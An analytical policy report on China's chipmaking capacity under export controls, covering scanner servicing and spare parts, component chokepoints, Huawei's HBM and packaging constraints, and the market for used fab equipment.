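| Work on an immersion scanner | Interval in pulses | Time at a busy fab |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and small repairs | | Continuous, by engineers at the fab, from ChinaTalk |
| Replacing the laser gas | About 100 million on older lasers, over 1 billion on later ones | About a day; more than a week |
| Specialised maintenance of the scanner | | About 6 months, from the American Enterprise Institute |
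| Servicing the light source | 30 billion; 40 billion with the 2017 chamber | 7–8 months; about 10 months |
| Replacing the discharge chamber | 60–70 billion | 15–18 months |
| Replacing the module that narrows the laser's range of wavelengths | 60–110 billion | 15–28 months |

The last two rows describe lasers from Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor, and newer parts may last longer. The times are therefore a rough guide.

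An etcher needs different maintenance because it removes material with a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which also erodes the inside of the machine. Engineers open the chamber, clean off deposits, replace worn parts such as the ring around the wafer, and run test wafers before production resumes. They also check the power supply, because a small change in power alters how fast and how evenly the machine etches. Fabs schedule this work by hours of plasma use, so the interval depends on what the machine is etching and how heavily the fab uses it.

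Many worn parts go back to the manufacturer for repair. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned from customers and its own factories. A fab that lost ASML's service would therefore lose access to repairs as well as new parts.

### Who may service advanced Chinese fabs

According to McGuire, the American rules of October 2022 stopped Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from visiting advanced Chinese fabs or supporting them remotely. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to work there, and companies from allied countries keep staff at such fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

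In September 2024, the Dutch government said that ASML needs a licence to provide spare parts and software updates for restricted scanners already in China, including the NXT:1980i (AJOT, 2024). The requirement applies to parts, software and technology that ASML developed specially for the machines (Taipei Times, 2024). The Netherlands could therefore cut off many parts by refusing licences, without passing a new law.

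ASML is allowed to keep these scanners running but not to improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1 per cent, according to Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times. The limit does not apply to the independent engineers who fit parts from dismantled machines in Chinese fabs. A new wafer stage may also be more accurate than the worn one it replaces. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* notes that it is technically and legally difficult to tell a replacement from an upgrade.

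American officials were already pressing the Dutch to go further in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). That August, Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands would let ASML's licences to service and supply parts for its best immersion scanners in China lapse at the end of the year (van Gerven, 2024). Evertiq predicted that the machines would become inoperable from 2025. Within two weeks, the Dutch foreign ministry indicated that it planned no additional servicing restrictions. ASML continued to service scanners in China, so Evertiq's prediction went untested.

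### The suppliers behind the toolmakers

Toolmakers also depend on chokepoints. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and is ASML's only supplier of lenses and other critical optics for immersion scanners. Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines ASML can build, and ASML tells investors that a long interruption at Zeiss would effectively put ASML out of business. But lenses last much longer than laser chambers, so withholding Zeiss optics would do more to stop production of new scanners than to disable existing ones.

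Cymer and Gigaphoton supply the light sources for ASML's immersion scanners, and the main Chinese alternative is Beijing RSLaser. In 2018, RSLaser shipped China's first domestically made high-power excimer laser, the type used in DUV scanners. But its 193-nanometre prototype is meant for 90 nm and 65 nm production, and Tom's Hardware places it generations behind what 28 nm immersion production requires.

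Etching and deposition machines need other specialised components. An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with an electric charge and helps control its temperature. Japanese ceramics companies such as NGK Insulators are important suppliers of these chucks. A radio-frequency power supply turns mains electricity into the rapidly alternating current that creates the plasma. The American companies Advanced Energy and MKS are among the leading makers.

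Chinese toolmakers need the same kinds of components for their own machines, so refusing to sell a power supply can delay the building of a new Chinese etcher as well as the repair of an American one. A control on components can also be harder to get around than a control on finished machines, because a fab that switches to a Chinese etcher may still depend on the foreign part inside it.

At a House subcommittee hearing on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents on 20 November 2025, McGuire testified that the United States had put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocked American component sales to most of the major ones. Its allies had not done the same, and restricted only components specially designed for the machines they controlled countrywide. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of such components, and toolmakers often design their machines to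 accept parts from competing vendors, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy an American part could often buy a Japanese one.

McGuire recommended extending the foreign direct product rule to all Chinese toolmakers and suspending the exemptions for allies until they adopted equivalent controls. To restrict servicing, he proposed using General Prohibition 10, a US rule against dealing in goods connected with an export violation. The Commerce Department would declare that advanced Chinese fabs had probably acquired equipment illegally or would use it to make chips illegally. Any company, American or foreign, could then need a licence to service machines there.

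The American Enterprise Institute's April 2026 report also supports component controls but would control whole machines first. It predicts less evasion through parts purchases because assembling a scanner from separate parts is far harder than buying a complete one. That reasoning works well for lithography but less well for etching, where Chinese companies already build complete machines and the foreign components may be harder to replace than the machines themselves.

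### Photoresist and laser gas

A fab also uses up materials every day, and photoresist has the most concentrated supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* (early 2023) says a handful of Japanese companies make the vast majority of it, with the American company DuPont a distant fourth. Suppliers adjust each resist to the customer's process, so a fab that changes supplier has to test the new product and retune its machines. Most kinds of resist also keep for months rather than years.

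Japan could therefore stop most lithography in another country fairly quickly. SemiAnalysis argued for ending resist shipments to China because foreign governments don't know which node each existing scanner is printing. But ending those shipments would also stop ordinary chip production.

Japan did not restrict these sales when SemiAnalysis wrote, and the control list it adopted in July 2023 covered equipment but not resist. The Wassenaar lists include resists for wavelengths below 193 nanometres, so EUV resist needs a licence, but the 193-nanometre resist for China's immersion scanners is not covered. A wider control would need agreement from other countries as well as Japan, since Korean buyers turned to Belgium for EUV resist in 2019.

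Laser gas gives the allies less leverage because China produces neon, which makes up more than 96 per cent of the gas in an immersion scanner's laser. Most of China's neon comes from gas separated at its steelworks. Instability in Ukraine, then a major supplier, once pushed neon prices up sharply.

### How long scanners would run without service

The MATCH Act would make allied servicing of advanced Chinese fabs much harder, but experts disagree about the likely effect. ChinaTalk reports that some expect all the affected machines to be inoperable within a year. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV scanners running without ASML. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a milder forecast, in which yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. A worn scanner may lose the accuracy needed for AI chips long before it stops printing simpler chips.

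These forecasts don't include a calculation, but the life of a laser chamber suggests similar timing. If each chamber lasts 15 months and the chambers in Chinese scanners are evenly spread in age when supplies stop, half the scanners would need a new chamber within seven and a half months, 80 per cent within a year and all within 15 months.

Spare parts could keep the machines running much longer. If Chinese fabs had one new chamber in storage for every scanner, the first machine would stop after 15 months and the last after 30. A forecast of one year assumes that fabs have few spares. Chinese fabs have had reason to stockpile since at least 2024, and the act would give them months more to do so before allied controls were due.

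They could also move parts from one scanner to another. On the same assumptions, the chambers in 350 scanners would have about 2,600 months of use left in total. By the previous section's estimate, SMIC's present 7 nm and 5 nm capacity needs the equivalent of 6 to 17 scanners. Seventeen scanners would use up those months in about 13 years. SMIC's planned fivefold expansion would need up to 85 scanners, which would use them up in about two and a half years.

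This is only an illustration, since other parts wear out too and chambers don't fit every laser. It would also mean shutting down fabs that make ordinary chips. But a government determined to have AI chips could accept that, so a service ban might reduce China's supply of car and phone chips before its supply of AI chips.

ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop, mainly because they could hire the people who now service the machines, at higher pay, if the toolmakers left. ASML and Tokyo Electron usually hire service engineers in China rather than sending them from the Netherlands or Japan. The industry also relies on subcontractors, which in China are likely to be Chinese companies. ASML lists as a risk to its service revenue that customers may do more of the work themselves or find another supplier.

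That argument assumes that the engineers can work without ASML's support. ChinaTalk acknowledges that staff from abroad may come in for some specialised jobs. It also notes that ASML advertised a service job in China that requires access to technology controlled under US rules. An engineer may know how to replace a module but have no lawful access to the software or instructions needed to calibrate it.

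ASML's experience with its own older machines suggests how hard this could be. It wants to keep the PAS 5500, a scanner from the early 1990s, in service until at least 2035. Suppliers have stopped supporting some parts and experienced engineers have retired, so ASML has had to redesign electronics, recover documentation and even use reverse engineering. The work has succeeded, which shows that a skilled team can keep a machine running after its original parts are no longer available. But a Chinese team would be working on a more complex machine without ASML's records.

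ChinaTalk considers parts a bigger problem than people. It suggests that RSLaser could replace the light sources, but this looks unlikely for now because the prototype was designed for much older production. Unauthorised suppliers could copy simpler parts from leaked designs. ChinaTalk also finds the bill too vague to tell whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers if ASML had to leave.

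TrendForce (2025) relays a claim in The National Interest, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese engineers damaged an ASML scanner while trying to reverse-engineer it and had to ask ASML for help. The sourcing is weak, and even if the story is true, taking a scanner apart to copy it is harder than routine maintenance.

Better evidence comes from October 2022, when American toolmakers, including three of the world's five largest, stopped supplying and servicing SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line. The fab kept running, expanded its capacity and improved its yields, according to McGuire's testimony three years later.

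But ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed. American companies could not supply some Chinese customers, and the two companies' revenue from those customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 per cent. McGuire also warns that SMIC subsidiaries under looser rules could pass equipment and components to restricted plants. A fab can buy another company's etcher when an American one fails, but no Chinese company yet offers an equal replacement for an ASML scanner. The episode makes it seem unlikely that every kind of machine would quickly fail, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to scanners.

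Maintenance records would settle much of the dispute. If American etching machines at SMIC ran almost as reliably in 2025 as in 2022, local engineers and unofficial parts are probably good enough to maintain that kind of machine. ASML's service records could show how often a scanner repair needs a part, a software update or a specialist from outside China. The size of Chinese parts stocks matters just as much. Dutch licensing officials may know more about those stocks than most, because they see ASML's applications to ship parts for restricted scanners.

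### Whether a ban would help a Chinese toolmaker

The engineer @lithos_graphein opposes the ban for a different reason and thinks it would help Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has begun making China's own immersion scanners. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Aishengna's machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's. The machine could still give Chinese fabs a fallback if foreign governments restricted servicing.

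The argument is that Aishengna cannot get free access to the scanners as long as ASML maintains them. If ASML had to leave, some 350 machines worth more than $25 billion would need a new service company. Aishengna could take the job, study the machines part by part and collect the data they generate. @lithos_graphein considers the data more valuable than the hardware. ASML uses it to improve each new design, and even the fabs that run the scanners cannot see it. With that information, Aishengna could learn to build the machines that the controls now deny to China.

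For this to happen, Aishengna would have to read the data without ASML's software, and the data would have to supply what the company lacks. The second condition is doubtful for optics and lasers, where Chinese suppliers are weak. An engineer could use measurements of how a Zeiss lens behaves under heat to help correct for the distortion, but not to learn how to make the lens.

The hardware part of the argument is weaker because China already owns the scanners, independent engineers already work on them, and a company needs to take apart only one machine. A ban would, however, give Aishengna access to a whole fleet. By comparing hundreds of scanners over several years, it could learn which parts fail and why, which is hard to learn any other way.

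If most scanners stopped within a year of losing ASML's support, Aishengna would have little time to collect useful data. If Chinese engineers kept them running, the ban would fail to cut chip production and would also give a future competitor years of experience. A partial ban would reduce that risk by letting ASML stay at older fabs, although those fabs could pass parts to the restricted ones.

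To judge the argument, outsiders would need to know whether ASML can erase or lock the data before leaving, and how much access Aishengna already has. If Aishengna's engineers already work on ASML scanners inside Chinese fabs, a ban would give away less than @lithos_graphein fears.

### Remote disabling

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely. Later reports of a "kill switch" mostly repeat this story.

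ASML monitors its EUV machines online, knows where all 340 are and says that only it can move them, according to news.at's *Hat China die wichtigste Maschine der Welt ergattert?*. Hardwareluxx's *US-Regierung* adds that ASML notices at once if a machine stops, behaves unusually or loses its connection. This monitoring does not by itself prove that ASML can switch a machine off.

The Bloomberg report was about EUV machines, and ASML says none of those are in China. There is no public evidence that ASML can remotely disable the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs. Even if it could, a fab might block the command by disconnecting the scanner from outside networks, unless the machine also needed regular authorisation from ASML to keep running. Using such a switch would go much further than a service ban, because it would shut down working machines that customers had bought lawfully, including those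 that make ordinary chips.

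## Memory and packaging as separate bottlenecks

A Chinese fab that keeps its scanners running can make more logic dies, but a die can't work as an accelerator until a packager joins it to fast memory. Each accelerator model needs dies, memory stacks and assembly in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one leaves some of the others unused. In 2026, Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

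### The scarcest input sets the output

Let L be the number of logic dies a company can get in a year, H the number of HBM stacks, and P the number of modules its packagers can assemble. If each module needs l dies, h stacks and one assembly, then

*modules started = min(L ÷ l, H ÷ h, P ÷ 1)*

*modules finished = modules started × packaging yield*

The research group Epoch AI describes Huawei's Ascend 950DT as two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each with four HBM stacks. It estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of these modules in 2026. If 80 per cent of assemblies succeed, as Epoch AI assumes elsewhere in its analysis, Huawei has to start 300,000 modules and use 1.2 million stacks. For logic, the American Enterprise Institute report gives Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. Packaging capacity is harder to find, but Huawei finished about 800,000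 accelerators in 2025, which at the same yield means its packagers can attempt at least a million a year. If all the dies went into the 950DT, the result would be

*min(1,600,000 ÷ 2, 1,200,000 ÷ 4, 1,000,000 ÷ 1) = min(800,000, 300,000, 1,000,000) = 300,000*

Memory sets the limit, and more of the other two inputs would add nothing:

| Change in supply | Modules started | Modules finished | Change in output |
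|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 | 240,000 | |
| Twice as many logic dies | 300,000 | 240,000 | None |
| Twice the assembly capacity | 300,000 | 240,000 | None |
| Twice as many HBM stacks | 600,000 | 480,000 | +100% |
| Unlimited HBM stacks | 800,000 | 640,000 | +167% |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 300,000 | 270,000 | +12.5% |

Better packaging yield helps because every failed module wastes four good stacks. With unlimited HBM, logic becomes the limit.

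Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Half are 950PRs, which use the same two dies as the 950DT but probably carry a slower, cheaper type of memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with stored or smuggled foreign HBM, and 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM. Each of these models contains two dies, so 1.5 million accelerators need 3 million dies, or 3.75 million after allowing for packaging losses. That is more than twice Huawei's reported die target. If Huawei could not exceed that target, the supply of logic dies would limit it to 640,000 accelerators.

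The target is probably too low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, which would take over 10 million dies. Huawei's choices also suggest that memory is scarcer than dies. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR is therefore better suited to processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, than to generating the answer, which requires fetching the model's data from memory repeatedly. Huawei would be unlikely to put 1.5 million dies into the weaker version if it were short of them. Patel and colleagues also report that in the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls and did not ask for lithography machines.

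The American Enterprise Institute report still calls logic the most consequential of the three bottlenecks and the hardest to replicate. Both views can be right, because the input that takes longest to replace isn't necessarily the one that runs out first.

### How memory makers build a stack

An HBM stack consists of DRAM dies with copper wires running straight through them. The usual process has five stages:

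1. A fab makes the DRAM wafer, etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. Engineers call these vertical wires through-silicon vias, or TSVs.
2. Workers glue the wafer to a carrier and grind it down to about 50 micrometres.
3. A cutting machine separates the dies, and the maker discards the faulty ones.
4. A bonder stacks eight or twelve good dies on a base die, which passes data between the memory and the accelerator. Tiny solder bumps connect each layer to the next.
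5. The maker tests the finished stack and sends it to a packager.

Some HBM makers heat and press each die into place separately. SK Hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with resin. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reports that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, chose the same method for its HBM3.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has progressed from HBM2 through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4, and each generation moves more data than the last. HBM4 doubled the number of data lines per stack from 1,024 to 2,048.

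Yield losses compound in a stack, as they do in multi-patterning. If each of eight layers has a 96 per cent chance of working, 72 per cent of stacks work; at 84 per cent per layer, 25 per cent do. Assembling a stack is nevertheless less difficult than making the DRAM dies with an advanced process, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. CXMT already makes modern DRAM in volume, so it starts from a better position in HBM than Chinese toolmakers do in EUV.

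Several companies sell the machines for most of these steps, and many of the machines reach China without an export licence. The table follows Epoch AI except for the row on heat-and-pressure bonding, which comes from Patel and colleagues.

| Step | Leading makers | Export control on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Covers Lam's machines but not Tokyo Electron's |
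| Filling the vias | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited |
| Cutting out dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Temporary bonding to carriers | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding with heat and pressure | Hanmi | Yes, for advanced machines |
| Bonding copper directly to copper | EV Group, Besi | No |
| Inspecting the bonds | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

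According to Patel and colleagues, the control on bonders does little because a memory maker can run older bonders more slowly at little extra cost. They see more promise in restricting the etching machines that make the vias, but Japanese suppliers were still selling these machines to CXMT in 2025. CXMT had also bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though the December 2024 additions left it out. Controlling CXMT alone would leave another gap, since Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are learning to make vias and stack dies for CXMT.

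### The memory and dies Huawei stored

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM sales to China and gave companies until 31 December to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, the controls cover anything more advanced than HBM2E. But most of what China rushed to buy was HBM2E, so buyers apparently expected the controls to cover it too.

Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the weeks between the announcement of the ban and its deadline. Samsung had struggled to win orders for Western accelerators and had memory to sell. Chinese buyers got 11.4 million stacks directly from Samsung and about 13 million in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Dylan Patel argues in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that the US government made this possible by signalling the ban for nine months before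 imposing it.

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei received 80 per cent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks, its production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory probably saved Huawei another 1.5 million stacks, which brings the number of additional chips to 430,000. On these assumptions, the stock runs out in 2026.

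The smuggling figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues say the distributors attached HBM to non-functional chips to get it into China. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, but not that all smuggling had stopped.

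Huawei also built up a stock of logic dies, although TSMC had stopped supplying it in 2020. In 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies and blame poor customer screening. An American rule could forbid TSMC to serve Huawei, but it worked only if TSMC recognised who was behind an order. A TechInsights teardown of the 910C, cited by Notebookcheck, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

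In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Their production figures fit that date. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The accelerators from both years contained at least 2 million dies, or about 2.5 million including packaging losses. The TSMC stock could cover this and leave about 400,000 dies for 2026, and dies from SMIC would have made it last longer.

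### China's own HBM in 2026

Reports on CXMT's progress partly conflict. In May 2026, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed a Korean report that CXMT would begin mass-producing eight-layer HBM3 that year. Around the middle of the year, Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited industry insiders who said HBM3 was still in testing and would probably not reach mass production in 2026. On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was already making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation.

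The most detailed account is a late-October Reuters report, carried in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Reuters reported that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, and that limited production would start within two months. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. This makes the two sets of reports easier to reconcile, because CXMT may be using the name HBM3E for memory that performs like HBM3. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get almost three times as many usable stacks from the same wafers.

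People familiar with CXMT put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to the Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial HBM3E production in 2024, only about two years before CXMT, but they reached high volumes and have since moved to HBM4. CXMT plans a larger expansion for 2027 and raised 57.9 billion yuan (about $8.6 billion) from its stock market listing in July.

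Outside estimates of Chinese output in 2026 are similar. Patel and colleagues predicted about 2 million stacks from CXMT, and Epoch AI's model implies around 1.6 million from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC, for all Chinese customers. But the estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm. Both may also be too high, since CXMT was only preparing limited HBM3E production in late October. If Huawei received half as many stacks as Epoch AI assumes, it could make only 120,000 950DTs with Chinese memory.

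Huawei has been deploying the 950DT since August, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Huawei therefore has some memory of about HBM3 quality, but the deployment does not show who made it. Some customers who ordered in the autumn must wait until the second half of 2027. 世界新聞網's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年* reports that Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects volume production at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

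Huawei is also designing its own memory. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), it will present a stack with 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, at a conference in 2027. The design bonds five whole memory wafers together and joins them to a control chip without the usual vias. This gives denser connections, but the maker can't remove faulty dies before stacking. If 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59 per cent of the five-layer stacks would be free of faults, even with perfect bonding.

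Memory will probably become less of a constraint for China over the next two years. Epoch AI expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It divides the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two factors:

*gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM*

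In 2026, Nvidia's memory advantage over Huawei is 73-fold and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation per gigabyte, so the total gap is about 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11-fold, but Nvidia's newer chips do nine times as much calculation per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100-fold. Better logic dies would help Huawei more in 2028 than they do today. Smuggling ten times China's domestic HBM supply would bring Huawei to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028, and Epoch AI considers a flow of that size implausible.

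### Why packaging is easier to copy than lithography

TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, is named for its order of assembly, "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the dies and memory stacks on a wired base layer called an interposer, then mounts the assembly on a larger board that connects it to the server. TSMC uses an interposer because an ordinary circuit board can't hold the thousands of short wires that run between the dies and the stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large dies to eight memory stacks this way.

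TSMC has an advantage in packaging because it already makes most of the logic dies and can pass them straight to its packaging lines. Customers also have good reason not to try other packaging suppliers, since one bad assembly can ruin two large dies and eight expensive memory stacks. TSMC's packages are also getting larger. According to Epoch AI, the largest will grow between 2026 and 2028 from 5.5 to 14 times the area a scanner can print in one exposure.

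Competitors are gaining packaging business, mainly because TSMC's lines are full. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* cites a DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC will package 85.8 per cent of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. Orders for some server processors will go to ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its accelerators in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to do the same a year later. Chip designers have no comparable alternative to ASML for EUV lithography.

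China is also much stronger in packaging than in lithography. Foreign chipmakers have sent assembly work to companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. The work needs less precision, because the solder bumps under a die are hundreds of times further apart than the lines an immersion scanner prints. Asia Times calls packaging relatively immune to American technology blocks. DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packager, received Huawei's orders for modules similar to CoWoS. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) reports that Chinese companies announced nearly ten advanced packaging projects worth almost 40 billion yuan between May and July 2026.

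Huawei needs far less packaging capacity than TSMC has. If one packaging wafer holds 20 modules, the 750,000 HBM accelerators that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would need about 4,000 wafers a month. TSMC can process more than 106,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

TSMC's dominance therefore makes packaging a bottleneck for Nvidia and other designers that depend on the company, but gives little leverage over China. That could change as Chinese modules get bigger. Notebookcheck describes the 910C as somewhat shoddily packaged and prone to heat problems. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970 with little improvement in its transistors, so it will have to use larger dies or put more of them in each module. Each extra part makes the assembly more likely to fail. Epoch AI notes that its estimates become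 upper limits if packaging or logic runs short before memory.

### Allocation in a worldwide shortage

Buyers outside China are also short of memory and packaging, although no law forbids them to buy. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM output up to 2029 and expects the shortage to last until 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*. It has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, usually for five years. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that these contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has allocated all its HBM4 for 2027 and has long-term agreements with ten large customers, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026).

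CNews also reports an estimate that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. Buyers without a contract may get much less than half of what they want. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026. If supply is 100 units, demand is 200, and Nvidia gets all 52 units it wants, the other buyers want 148 units but have only 48 to share, so on average they get about a third of what they want. A new accelerator company could have a finished design and a place at a foundry and still be unable to build its product for lack of HBM.

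Packaging capacity is also scarce. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, Nvidia and Apple had the largest claims on TSMC's advanced production and packaging, while Amazon's chip unit had recently gained more 3 nm capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 per cent, and that customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay an extra premium. More capacity is coming, but packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six.

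A supplier's allocation has much the same effect as an export control on a buyer that goes without. SK Hynix can delay a company's accelerators for years by selling the memory to someone else, and the company has no official to appeal to. But suppliers choose customers for commercial reasons, so a buyer can improve its position by paying in advance or signing a longer contract. A Chinese company facing a presumption of denial for export licences can't lawfully improve its position that way.

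The shortage also affects the incentives to obey or evade the HBM control. Memory makers lose little by obeying it, because other customers will take the stacks they can't sell to China, but the shortage also makes smuggling more profitable. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to The Standard, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs have climbed.

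## The market for used chipmaking machines

A chipmaker can look for a used machine if a government refuses the licence for a new one or the toolmaker's order book is full. The seller is usually a fab, a leasing company or a dealer. A government that controls new sales by a few toolmakers therefore also has to watch everyone who owns one of their older machines.

*The Potential Role of the Secondary Market for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Namdar and Saénz, 2024), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, estimates that used sales were 5 to 10 per cent of new sales in the past. At that ratio, used sales in 2025 would have been about $6–12 billion. The study also cites a 2022 forecast of nearly $50 billion a year, which looks too high because it equals more than 40 per cent of all new fab equipment sales in 2025.

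### How a machine changes hands

Leasing companies and brokers buy machines that advanced chipmakers no longer need and resell them to makers of simpler chips, as Nikkei Asia's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment* described in 2022. Chipmakers that close a plant also sell its machines, sometimes as a complete production line. Toolmakers refurbish and resell some of their own older models, and online marketplaces such as Moov and Fabsurplus list machines from many sellers.

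A used AI chip works as soon as its new owner plugs it in, but a used machine needs much more work:

1. The buyer inspects the machine, if possible while it is still running in the old fab.
2. Technicians flush out toxic gases and chemicals, disconnect the power, gas and vacuum lines, and erase the seller's recipes, the settings for making a particular product.
3. Movers pack the machine in sealed crates. A scanner travels in several pieces and needs protection from shocks and changes in temperature.
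4. A refurbisher replaces worn parts and tests the machine.
5. Engineers at the new fab connect and calibrate it, then process test wafers until the results match those of the fab's other machines. They call this requalification.

A used machine's value can depend on its software licence and the toolmaker's support. Toolmakers usually license the software to the first buyer, so a new owner may have to pay for another licence or may not get one. Without a licence, engineers may be unable to run diagnostics or change important settings. The toolmaker also supplies parts, updates and calibration data as part of its support. A scanner that could return to production with a valid licence and a service contract may be worth little more than its parts without them, though a simple cleaning machine loses much less value.

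Buyers also struggle to find out what they are buying. Namdar and Saénz list obstacles from earlier research: sellers reveal little about a machine's condition and repairs, brokers keep prices secret, and manufacturers give identical items different product numbers. Some owners don't sell at all because they fear a competitor will learn from the machine.

### What the MIT study found

In the study, which the US government sponsored, Namdar and Saénz examined whether used equipment could relieve shortages like those of the pandemic. They interviewed seven senior executives and collected 7,927 listings from nine online platforms, covering 2010 to March 2024. The table shows each location's share of the listings that gave a location.

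| Type of machine | Listings | Share of all listings | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer cleaning | 3,150 | 40% | US 75% |
| Measurement | 1,932 | 24% | US 47%, South Korea 40% |
| Dicing, which cuts dies from the wafer | 1,236 | 16% | US 94% |
| Bonding | 1,088 | 14% | US 41%, Ireland 40% |
| Deposition | 344 | 4% | US 68% |
| Lithography | 177 | 2% | East Asia and the Pacific 69% |

Only 36 of the lithography listings gave a location, so the 69 per cent represents about 25 machines. The study doesn't separate immersion scanners from much older types, and it has no category for etching machines. It also counts listings rather than sales, and brokers who deal privately may never list their machines.

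Namdar and Saénz group machines by whether they are standard or customised for a particular chip, and by whether they work at the front end, where a fab builds circuits on the wafer, or at the back end, where workers cut, package and test the chips. They rate the resale potential of standard back-end machines highest, followed by customised back-end machines, standard front-end machines and customised front-end machines. A machine tuned to deposit one special material is hard to sell because it also has to suit the steps before and after it in the new fab.

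According to the interviews, the main buyers are research departments, start-ups and universities. Large companies such as TSMC and Texas Instruments rarely buy used machines for production. Demand is stronger for old chips that stay in use for a long time. An aircraft, for example, may need replacement chips for 25 years, and its manufacturer may insist that they be made on the same kind of machine as the originals.

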